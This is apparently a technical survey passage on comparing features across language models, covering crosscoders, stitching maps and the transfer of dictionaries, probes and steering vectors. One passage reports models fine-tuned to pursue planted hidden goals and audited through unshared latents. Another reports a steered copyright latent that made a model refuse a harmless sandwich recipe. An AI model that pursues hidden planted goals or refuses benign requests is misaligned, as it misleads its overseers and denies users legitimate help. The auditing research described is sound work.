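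In a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer such latents, but most of them passed. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize decoder length, so it is less likely to shrink a weak direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because it limits how many latents can be active and two separate latents use two of those places.

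The two crosscoders also differed in whether their more exclusive latents had more effect on predictions. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by decoder length and split them into a more exclusive and a less exclusive half. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half reduced the gap near the start of a response by 50%, and the less exclusive half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 penalty, the less exclusive half did slightly better.

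BatchTopK doesn't remove the bias towards shared latents, and may add to it. Minder and colleagues' version selects latents by their activation multiplied by the sum of their decoder lengths in the two models. A latent with a length of 1 in both models therefore ranks above an equally active one with a length of 1 in a single model.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken set aside part of the dictionary for each model. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, a latent reserved for model A is computed only from A's activations and helps reconstruct only those. It can't reduce the error in reconstructing B's activations, so training doesn't push it to represent a feature that both models share. In their main experiments, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model and shared the other 90%.

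Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the dedicated crosscoder on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each of two artificial models. The second model represented its concepts along transformed directions, to imitate a different architecture. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also did better than an earlier remedy from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which sets aside some latents for what the models have in common. But it usually produced more false positives, which were reserved latents that matched either a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they want to find safety problems, where missing a difference is worse than checking one that turns out to be false. The false positives are a serious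 drawback for estimating how much two models differ.

### Llama against Qwen

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of aligned activations from web pages and chat transcripts. The dedicated and standard crosscoders each explained 81.7% of the variance. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents most biased towards each model were not fully exclusive to it. Their average relative decoder norms imply that their decoder vectors for the other model were still roughly an eighth to a fifth as long as those for the favoured model.

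The best-known exclusive latent, in Qwen's part of the dictionary, concerned alignment with the Chinese government's positions. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction to Qwen's activations made the model produce text resembling propaganda, while subtracting it led to more truthful answers. A latent in Llama's part had a similar effect on claims of American superiority.

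A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, revealed a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The DeepSeek model had a latent for the Chinese government's positions. Earlier work had led the researchers to look for the political latents, but they had not expected the copyright one.

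To check whether such latents were exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to map each latent's direction from one model to the other. They strengthened the original direction in one model and the mapped direction in the other, then had a Claude model rate how similar the effects were. They converted the rating into an exclusivity score from 1 to 5, where 5 means the effects had nothing in common. All the latents above scored 5. Among sampled latents with clear effects, those from the reserved parts scored 5 more often than the most exclusive latents of the standard crosscoder.

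A score of 5 can also mean that the map failed. One Llama latent with this score made Llama write about floating islands, while the mapped direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", though Qwen probably has a feature for islands. A random sample of other latents with the top score included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and dowries in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity refers to a particular representation, not to what a model knows. Even this weaker claim holds only if the map would have found an equivalent direction had one existed.

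Some of the reserved latents may not be specific to one model. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, and most of these concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Several topics, including attempts to bypass a model's safety training, appeared in both models' reserved latents. The researchers suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms, but they also count these duplicates as possible false positives. A reserved latent can't become shared even when the other model has the same feature, so the design still allows the decoupling that BatchTopK was meant to discourage.

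The political latents are more convincing than the rest because no equivalent appeared in the other model's reserved part and their effects fit known differences in the models' behaviour. A latent for the Chinese government's positions appeared with all three random training seeds, although with one its description covered authoritarian governments more generally. The latent for American superiority appeared with two of the three.

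### Mixture-of-experts against dense models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is split into several smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all its weights on every token. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained one small model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. They then trained a crosscoder on the third-layer outputs of both models, and it explained about 87% of the variance.

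| Class | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense model only | 3,226 | 14% |
| Mixture-of-experts model only | 910 | 4% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. The counts support the claim that it learns fewer, at least in this crosscoder, but the claim that they are more specialised is harder to accept. The latents exclusive to that model fired more often than the shared ones, and the researchers had not yet examined what any of them respond to.

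The 82% isn't a reliable measure of overlap either. Separately trained models have unrelated axes, so a shared feature can have perpendicular directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues, however, found that many latents a standard crosscoder had classed as shared had nearly perpendicular directions, and took this as a sign that it overstated sharing. They therefore designated some latents as shared and forced each of these to have the same direction in both models. That constraint suits a model and its fine-tuned version, but not two separately trained models. Some of the 18,940 latents are therefore shared because the researchers designated them as shared, and they do not report how many.

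The comparison also lacks a control for ordinary variation between training runs. If two dense models trained from different seeds also had 18% of their latents outside the shared class, the architecture would explain none of that 18%.

### When a larger sample removes the difference

SharedSAE fixes every decoder direction at length 1, so decoder lengths can't show whether a latent is exclusive to one model. Ognev and colleagues instead let each model select its own latents and counted how often it selected each one. They classed a latent as specific to a model if that model was the only one to select it on at least 0.1% of positions.

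On 20,000 positions, 1,397 latents were specific to one model. The researchers then repeated the count on 100,000 positions:

| Class on 100,000 positions | Of the 1,397 latents |
|---|---|
| Still specific to one model | 305 (22%) |
| Shared by two or more models | 497 (36%) |
| Below the threshold in every model | 593 (42%) |

On 20,000 positions, the threshold is only 20 selections. A latent that one model selects 21 times and the others 19 times counts as specific to that model, and a few more pages of text could easily change its class. Latents shared by all four models were much more stable, with 92% staying in their class.

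The total reflects little of this instability. The larger sample yielded 1,144 specific latents, only 18% fewer than before, but nearly three quarters of them had not previously been classed as specific. Many of these may also be borderline cases, so an even larger sample could change the list again.

A latent that appears in only one model may still represent a feature that the other models have. Each model keeps only its 128 strongest latents on a token, so a latent can respond in all four models but rank in the top 128 in only one. When latents were selected jointly across all four models, the activations of the model-specific latents had a median correlation of 0.84 between models.

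Ognev and colleagues looked more closely at 66 specific latents for which this correlation was below 0.2 or could not be calculated. They removed the selection step and checked whether the other models responded at the 50 positions where each latent was strongest in its own model. At least one other model responded for 41 of the 66, and there was a weak response for one more. The remaining 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in only one model. Of these, 21 belonged to Gemma-3, whose activations are by far the largest, so some of them may reflect activation scale.

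The four models may share fewer than 99.93% of their features, because SharedSAE has no reserved latents and its training rewards codes that work for every model. A feature found only in Llama-3.2 might never get a latent, and would then be part of the variance the dictionary leaves unexplained.

### Why the percentages do not carry over

Studies that use decoder lengths to separate shared latents from exclusive ones use different formulas and cut-offs. The cut-offs are easier to compare when each is expressed as the maximum ratio of the shorter decoder direction's length to the longer one's at which a latent still counts as exclusive.

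| Comparison | Largest relative length | Latents classed as exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen, reserved latents | 0 | 10%, set in advance |
| Gemma-2-2B base and chat, L1 penalty | 0.2 | 3,176 for the chat model |
| Small reasoning model and two larger teachers | about 0.5 | 42 and 30 for the teachers |
| Dense and mixture-of-experts models | 0.6 | 18% |

A latent with lengths of 1 and 0.55 would count as exclusive in the last comparison but in none of the others. The third row comes from Yu and colleagues, whose teachers had 7 billion parameters and whose student had 1.5 billion. On the latents that the teachers dominated, the student's direction was on average about 30% as long as the teacher's, too long to count as exclusive under Minder and colleagues' rule. The small counts also leave out latents that only the student had, because the crosscoder included two nearly identical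 versions of the student. Such a latent would split its length between them, so neither would dominate it.

The cut-off would matter less if latents fell into clearly separate groups. In the Gemma comparison, the L1 crosscoder produced three distinct peaks, but Minder and colleagues showed that these came largely from the loss. Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear separation, so moving their cut-off would reclassify some latents.

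The share of latents that appear in only one model also doesn't measure how much they affect what that model does. When Ognev and colleagues stopped each model from selecting the latents specific to it, which are a few per cent of the dictionary, its explained variance changed by only about 0.001. These latents therefore contribute almost nothing to reconstruction, but even one rarely active latent can control whether a model refuses a request.

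These studies show that some latents with no obvious counterpart in another model correspond to real differences in behaviour. They don't give a credible figure for how many features are unshared, and the 10%, 18% and 0.07% can't be averaged into one. Any such figure would also need a baseline from training the same model with two different seeds.

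## Moving features between models and testing their effects

The evidence so far comes mostly from matching latents between two dictionaries or from training one dictionary on several models. A harder test is to take a direction found in one model, convert it to the other model's coordinates, and check whether it still works there. A best-match score can be high by luck because it is the highest of thousands of correlations. The transfer test avoids this problem because the conversion fixes the direction before anyone sees the result.

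A transferred feature has to work in the new model as well as activate at the right time. A transferred dictionary has to reconstruct the new model's activations. A transferred probe, a linear classifier that reads some property from activations, has to classify text correctly. A transferred steering vector, which researchers add to activations to push the output in some direction, has to change what the new model writes.

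### Carrying a direction from one space to another

The conversion uses a stitching map, a linear or affine map that researchers train to predict one model's activations from another's. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the two models' activations on the same token. One map goes from A to B and another goes back:

$$T_\uparrow(x_A) = P_\uparrow x_A + c_\uparrow \approx x_B, \qquad T_\downarrow(x_B) = P_\downarrow x_B + c_\downarrow \approx x_A .$$

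To use A's SAE on model B, we map B's activation into A's space, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(P_\downarrow x_B + c_\downarrow - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_B = P_\uparrow\,(W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}) + c_\uparrow ,$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU or TopK. Both maps are affine, so we can multiply out the brackets and get an ordinary SAE for B, with the weights

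$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}} P_\downarrow, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}} .$$

The constants $c_\uparrow$ and $c_\downarrow$ change only the biases. Each decoder direction $d_i$ becomes $P_\uparrow d_i$, and each encoder row $w_i$, written as a column, becomes $P_\downarrow^{\top} w_i$.

A probe works like an encoder row. If it computes $w \cdot x_A + \beta$ in A, applying it to the mapped activation gives

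$$w \cdot (P_\downarrow x_B + c_\downarrow) + \beta = (P_\downarrow^{\top} w)\cdot x_B + (w \cdot c_\downarrow + \beta).$$

A steering vector transfers between models the same way a decoder direction does. Adding $v$ to $x_A$ moves the mapped activation by $T_\uparrow(x_A + v) - T_\uparrow(x_A) = P_\uparrow v$, because the constant term in $T_\uparrow$ cancels.

Vectors that read from the activations therefore need a different conversion from vectors that write to them. Suppose B's activations match A's, except that the first coordinate is doubled. The activation (3, 4) in A is then (6, 4) in B. A probe with weights (1, 1) gives 7 in A. The correct conversion changes its weights to (0.5, 1), so it also gives 7 in B. Converting the probe like a steering vector would change its weights to (2, 1), and it would give 16. The two conversions agree only when the map is a rotation, as in McCann's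 comparison of two copies of Pythia-70m.

### Small and large models of one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. They chose a layer in the smaller model, found the layer in the larger one with the highest SVCCA score, and trained both maps together on web text with the loss

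$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \lVert T_\uparrow(x_A) - x_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(x_B) - x_A \rVert^2 \\ &+ \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x_A)) - x_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(x_B)) - x_B \rVert^2 .\end{aligned}$$

The first two terms reward accurate prediction. The last two, weighted by $\alpha = 1$, push each map to undo the other. If the maps did not undo each other, a transferred SAE would distort activations even if the original SAE were perfect.

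To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran one model up to the chosen layer and mapped its activations into the other model, which finished the computation. The table shows next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
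| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits how well the stitched model performs. That fits the GPT-2 results, where the stitched model predicts almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small. In the other two families, a stitched model that starts in the smaller model and finishes in the larger one predicts clearly worse than the smaller model alone, so the map must lose information that matters for prediction. Still, one model's later layers can make considerable use of another model's activations, which a correlation between latents can't show.

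Transferred dictionaries worked only moderately well without further training:

| Dictionary moved from | to | Explained variance before | after | Added loss before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

"Added loss" is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The fall in explained variance is much larger than the 0.025 that McCann found between two copies of the same small model. Part of the fall is unavoidable because a dictionary from Gemma-2-2B can only read from and write to 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, however good the map is.

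A transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160m, Chen and colleagues reached an explained variance of about 90% with 30% to 50% less computation than when they started from random weights. This total includes the map, which takes only about 1% of the computation needed to train a dictionary, but excludes training the smaller model's dictionary. The method therefore saves computation only for someone who already has that dictionary or wants it anyway. The advantage may also shrink in longer runs. In rough fits for Pythia and GPT-2, the error fell more slowly with added computation from the transferred start than from a random one.

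Latents that started from the transferred dictionary moved less during training than those that started from random directions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the map had placed them close to their final positions. But Paulo and Belrose's work on random seeds showed that one model has many different dictionaries of similar quality. Training may have settled on the one nearest its starting point, so a dictionary trained from scratch on the larger model might not contain the same latents.

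### Transferred probes and steering vectors

Probes transferred better than whole dictionaries. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m for eight text classification tasks and applied them to Pythia-160m. Probes that used the full activation were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used between 1 and 50 transferred latents also beat random latents on most tasks, but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining these probes on the same latents in the larger model recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The transferred latents therefore contained the relevant information, but the probes' original weights no longer combined it correctly.

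The researchers tried to steer the two Gemma-2 models to answer English prompts in each of 20 other languages. A language's steering vector was the difference between a model's average activation on text in that language and its average activation on the English equivalent. The table shows the share of answers in the intended language for some of these languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
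|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

Without steering, the models almost never answered in another language, so even the average is well above zero. But some languages transfer almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Surprisingly, the larger model responded much better to the smaller model's French vector than to its own, and the same happened with Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. A model's own vector therefore doesn't always work best, and the method for finding these vectors is clearly unreliable in the larger model.

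Languages that are common in OpenWebText, the mostly English collection used to train the maps, tended to transfer better, which makes the failures hard to interpret. Gemma-2-9B responds well to its own Greek vector, so it has a usable direction for Greek. The map from the smaller model may have missed that direction because the map's training text contained so little Greek. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar problem in a second experiment, where vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Those vectors came from prompts with special chat markers that were absent from the maps' training text.

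### Semantic and structural latents

Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of latent transfer best. They had a language model rewrite each sentence in a set five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content. For example, a sentence about buying three kinds of fruit might become one about fostering three kinds of animal. They called a latent structural if it was consistently active across all the versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, and semantic otherwise. They then measured how well each latent's attribution scores (Bricken and colleagues' measure of effect) correlated before and after transfer.

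Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic latents transferred very well and many very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, while the features that handle grammar stay much the same. They also mention a simpler explanation. Structural latents fire more often, so they account for more of the variation in the activations, and a map trained to minimise squared error will preserve them first. Comparing structural and semantic latents that fire equally often would help to separate these explanations.

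A few latents with a known role in GPT-2 small kept that role in GPT-2 medium. Two of them mainly affect how confident the model is, because they write to directions that barely favour any particular token. Another switches off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text. After transfer, this latent still switched off a head in the larger model, but it also switched on a different one, because the layers that read it are different.

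### Reusing labels for a new model

If directions transfer between models, their descriptions might too, and researchers would not have to interpret every new model from scratch. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a labelled dictionary for Gemma-2-2B to interpret GPT-2, three Qwen2.5 models, Ministral-8B and three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500,000 short texts through each pair of models and recorded each unit's highest activation on each text, so they did not need to align different tokenizers. Their most successful map was orthogonal Procrustes, which can rotate or reflect a space but not stretch it.

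Puri and colleagues used this map to convert single Gemma latents into directions in another model, then ranked texts by how closely they matched each direction. The average precision for finding texts that activated the original latent was between 0.36 and 0.49, which is well above the 0.046 expected by chance but leaves many errors. In a second test, they looked for 454 neurons in one Llama layer that already had reliable descriptions. They ran texts matching each description through Gemma, mapped the resulting pattern of latents into Llama, and nearly always found the right neuron at the top of the ranking.

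In the second test, the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right neuron always comes first, was 0.97 with Procrustes and 0.03 with ordinary linear regression. Both methods were tested on the same models, neurons and texts, so the difference came entirely from how the researchers fitted the map. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a feature unless several kinds of map have failed.

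Puri and colleagues also steered the other models towards ten concepts. For each direction, they measured how far steering closed the gap between the unsteered share of on-topic text and 100%. Mapped directions closed about 24% of the gap in GPT-2 and 25% in Qwen2.5-3B, while random directions closed less than 2%. In Llama, steering single layers closed 27% to 55%, and steering several at once closed 85%. These scores use the best steering strength for each concept and don't penalise incoherent text. In one published example, Llama was steered towards Reddit comments and mostly repeated that it didn't understand the joke.

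In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a crosscoder-like dictionary of 65,536 latents on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and planned to label it once. To attach a fifth model, they fit only a linear decoder that predicts the new model's activations from the latents the other four activate. This decoder explained about 41% of the variance for Mistral and 27% for Qwen2.5, compared with 65% and 47% when each was one of the four original models.

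Wu and Che treat the drop for Qwen as a measure of how much Qwen represents that the other models don't, but some of the drop would occur even if Qwen had no features of its own. The dictionary's encoder reads the activations of all four original models, so Qwen's activations help to choose the latents when it is one of those four but not when it is attached later.

The attached decoders transfer some control over behaviour. Wu and Che found latents that distinguish refusing a request from complying with it, and strengthened the corresponding directions in the attached models. Mistral then refused 58% of 100 harmful requests, up from 28%, and Qwen refused 98%, up from 74%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

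What the shared latents miss can also control behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the attached models to pursue planted goals, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, then trained a small extra dictionary on what the shared one failed to reconstruct. In all six runs, the latent most specific to the planted behaviour also represented it, and suppressing six such directions stopped the behaviour completely. An attached model can therefore look familiar when examined through the shared latents, even if an unshared latent controls an important behaviour.

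*explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses one model's verbalizer to describe another model's latents. A verbalizer is a model that turns activations into text. It is half of a natural language autoencoder, and the other half, a reconstructor, turns the text back into activations (Neuronpedia, 2026). The post maps 45 decoder directions from Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma-3-27B with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. Gemma's verbalizer then explains the mapped directions, and Qwen's verbalizer explains the originals.

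Each Gemma explanation was closer to the Qwen explanation of the same latent than to those of the other latents. The average difference in cosine similarity was 0.16, or 0.21 with an average Gemma activation mixed in to make the input look more natural. But the meaning sometimes changed. For one latent, the Qwen explanation was about preparing food in general, while the Gemma explanation was about preparing mushrooms. One likely cause is that the map was fitted on only about 800 sentences, far fewer than the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's activations, which left many directions poorly constrained. The experiment also covers only one pair of models and a small set of latents chosen for their variety.

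### Whether shared latents have the same effects

SharedSAE, the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on four models, allows a more direct test because each latent has a decoder direction in every model. They first tested whole codes by encoding text with one model, decoding the result into another model's space, and running the rest of the second model's computation. On their scale for next-token prediction, where 1 means no change, the transferred codes scored 0.94 on average, while the models' own codes scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Divergence from the original predictions, a more sensitive measure, was about twice as large with transferred codes as with the models' own.

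A code from one model therefore contains most of what another model needs to predict text. This is partly because training rewarded this kind of reconstruction. The test also uses about 128 latents at a time, so it could succeed even if many individual latents had different effects in the two models.

To study single latents, the researchers scored descriptions of 100 of them in each model, using four measures:

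| Measure | What it tests | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the description is specific and unambiguous | 0.91–0.93 |
| Responsiveness | Whether the latent's activations correspond to the description | 0.90–0.92 |
| Purity | Whether the description separates the latent's activations from unrelated ones | 0.89–0.92 |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the latent causes the described behaviour | 0.37–0.46 |

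The ranges cover two ways of choosing the description. The first three measures concern when a latent fires, and a latent that scores well on them in one model nearly always scores well in the others. Faithfulness is the only one of these measures that concerns a latent's effects, and its scores agree much less between models. Two other scores, for how well a latent captures patterns in the input and how much it influences the output, correlated at 0.52 and 0.48.

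Some of the weak agreement on faithfulness may come from measurement noise. Average faithfulness was only 0.28 among latents with clear descriptions, and ordinary single-model dictionaries did little better, at 0.32 to 0.41. If most latents have weak effects, small measurement errors could change their ranking considerably. Repeating the measurement on one model would show the highest correlation possible with this much noise.

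Ognev and colleagues also measured which words each latent promotes. They strengthened 280 latents one at a time and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each model. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, because the comparison counted only identical strings. For example, one latent for geological layers promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 but their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. Latents for word fragments promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

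The researchers steered all four models with 12 labelled latents and had language models judge the resulting text without being told which latent had produced it. At a strength equal to the latent's normal strong activation, the share of texts showing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points in each model, with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but the text became noticeably less coherent, and at four times, the text was largely incoherent. Steering with random latents at equal strength changed the share by at most 4 points. Gemma-3's text was hard to follow even without steering, so the results on coherence apply only to the other three models.

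Whether steering worked depended heavily on the type of latent. At double strength, latents for geological layers and for text in capital letters steered all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition steered three. Latents for month names and for the years in citations did not work at any strength. A latent can fire reliably on a word without making the model more likely to write it, so some of the latents whose firing patterns match best across models are among the least useful for changing behaviour.

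### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a wider gap between what models represent and what they do. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to models from eight families. They compared the models' activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point.

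Usama and Chang then trained a probe on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, and tested the probe on the others. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for shuffled labels and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of the activations that the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it, and that similar representations don't imply similar reasoning.

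The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The probe beats the simple guess by only about three percentage points, so it shows little shared information. It may also detect something like question difficulty, which would help predict success but play no part in working out the answer. Removing such a signal should leave most answers unchanged, even in two models that reason identically. A better test would remove shared features that the answer depends on, such as those representing the numbers in an arithmetic problem.

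CKA is also a doubtful measure of what models have learned. Usama and Chang found a higher score between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). High similarity in the early layers may therefore come more from the shared input and architecture than from shared features. The low score in later layers is harder to dismiss, but those layers also prepare each model's output for its own vocabulary, so some divergence would be expected even if the models reached their answers in the same way.

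### What partial agreement in effects means

Two models can share a feature but use it differently. For example, the latents in the invented American and British models both fire on "Dr" but promote different next tokens. The same description of when the latent fires is correct for both models, but each model needs its own description of what the latent does. Models can therefore share features whose effects only partly agree, but partial agreement is weaker support for the full universality hypothesis, which covers circuits as well as features.

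To judge how closely effects agree between different models, we need to know how closely they agree between nearly identical ones. The logit weights of the Arabic latents correlated at only 0.23 between Bricken and colleagues' two copies of a one-layer transformer, so a correlation of 0.4 between models from different companies may not be far below what two copies of one model would produce. Ognev and colleagues measured a same-model baseline for firing but not for effects, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement in effects comes from differences between the models.

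A monitor that flags text about a certain subject depends only on when a latent fires, so a label from another model is a reasonable starting point. But anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by strengthening or removing a latent has to test the effect in that model, even if the label and firing pattern perfectly match those of a latent in another model.

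## How similarity changes with model size and training data

Researchers can't tell from the published scores how fast similarity falls as two models become less alike, because almost every pair of models differs in several ways at once. If they knew the rate and it were regular, they could predict how much of a feature dictionary would still apply to a model ten times larger, or to one trained on different text.

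### Why the scores do not form a curve

Lan and colleagues come closest to a series, since they applied one method to several pairs of dictionaries:

| Models | Layers | Latent pairs kept | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | roughly 10–30% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-70m twice, with different dictionary seeds | same layer, averaged | about 2–4% | 0.38 |
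| Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 |

Some of the differences have causes other than the models themselves. The low Pythia score probably comes from dictionaries trained on too little text. The Llama dictionaries differ from each other in size and type. They also come from a late layer, while both Gemma comparisons use middle layers.

The share of latent pairs that pass the filters matters as much as the SVCCA score, because the score is computed only from those pairs. Two models that share half their features could score close to 1, and so could two that share only a twentieth, as long as the shared features have the same arrangement in both models being compared. The score could therefore stay flat as model size changes, even if most of the shared features disappeared. The share of pairs kept is also an imperfect measure of how many features are shared, since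 undertrained dictionaries and short samples of text lower it too.

The choice of layer can change a similarity score even when the models stay the same. Ognev and colleagues normally read each model at about 85% of its depth. In their smaller set-up, a code from one model explained an average of 60.2% of the variance in another at that depth, and 65.2% at about half depth. This agrees with the higher scores that Lan and colleagues found in middle layers, but it doesn't prove that middle layers share more, because activations at half depth may be easier for any dictionary to reconstruct.

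### Base models and their tuned versions

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model, so a base model and its instruction-tuned version should be about as similar as two different models can be. The 0.84 for Gemma-1-2B fits this. Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma-2-9B with its tuned version at layers 9, 20 and 31. (Their appendix text calls the base model Gemma-2-2B, but the figure and the list of models both name Gemma-2-9B.) SVCCA was higher for closer layers, and RSA was low except between matching layers. On average, 22% of latent pairs passed the filters, less than half the share for Gemma-1-2B. This average includes pairs of distant layers, which may explain part of the difference, but even the best layer combination kept only about a third of pairs.

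A more demanding test is to apply one model's dictionary to the other without any conversion. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate dictionaries on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and of its chat version, using text from the Pile for both. They then ran each dictionary on each model:

| Dictionary from | Applied to | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Added prediction loss |
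|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |

The base model's dictionary preserves the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own dictionary does, although it explains less of the variance and needs more active latents. The drop in explained variance from base to chat is modest, at about 8 points. The chat model's dictionary transfers less well to the base model, where it adds more than twice as much loss as the base model's own dictionary. Kissane and colleagues needed no map between the models, whereas Chen and colleagues used one to move dictionaries between models of different sizes.

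The Mistral figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the marker that opens a text or at line breaks. Transferred dictionaries reconstructed these badly. Kissane and colleagues largely solved the problem by training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations. The updated dictionary was about as good as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

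Transfer also worked on Qwen1.5-0.5B, but it failed on Gemma-1-2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually widely. The same Gemma pair scored 0.84 on SVCCA. Both results can be right, because SVCCA allows for any linear change between the activation spaces and direct reuse allows for none. Fine-tuning might have rotated or stretched Gemma's activation space while keeping the features in much the same arrangement. The 0.84 may also describe only one or a few directions and miss larger changes in others. Researchers could test these explanations by fitting a map between the two Gemma models, as McCann did for two copies of Pythia-70m, and checking whether the dictionary then works.

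Successful reuse of a dictionary after fine-tuning has more than one possible explanation. Kissane and colleagues took it as a sign that the original and fine-tuned models' activations are very similar. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, in *Feature Drift*, propose instead that the feature space stays relevant after fine-tuning but the model uses its features differently. If so, good reconstruction would be weak evidence of how much the model's behaviour had changed.

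The Llama comparison is harder to interpret. Its low score of 0.30 probably reflects the layer and the dictionaries at least as much as the models, so it may not mean that two releases of one model family differ more than two Gemma models of very different sizes. Lan and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with a base Llama 3.1, so the models differ in both release and tuning. They also matched latents on only 10,000 tokens, in which a latent that fires once in 5,000 tokens would be expected to fire just twice. The pairs they kept had an average activation correlation of 0.66, and SVCCA scores were similarly low in the late layers of Pythia and Gemma.

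### Training text for models and for dictionaries

In these comparisons, "training data" can mean either the text a language model learned from or the text researchers ran through the finished model to train its dictionary. Changing the dictionary's training text can change the latents even though the model stays the same. Researchers also need a third body of text to match the latents.

The choice of text used to compare features seems to affect geometric similarity less than activation correlations. When Lan and colleagues matched latents from Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m on 40,000 tokens of RedPajama, a large public text collection, they got about the same geometric similarity scores (SVCCA and RSA) as on OpenWebText. Wang and colleagues found that the average best-match correlation between Pythia and Mamba features ranged from 0.68 to 0.745 depending on the text.

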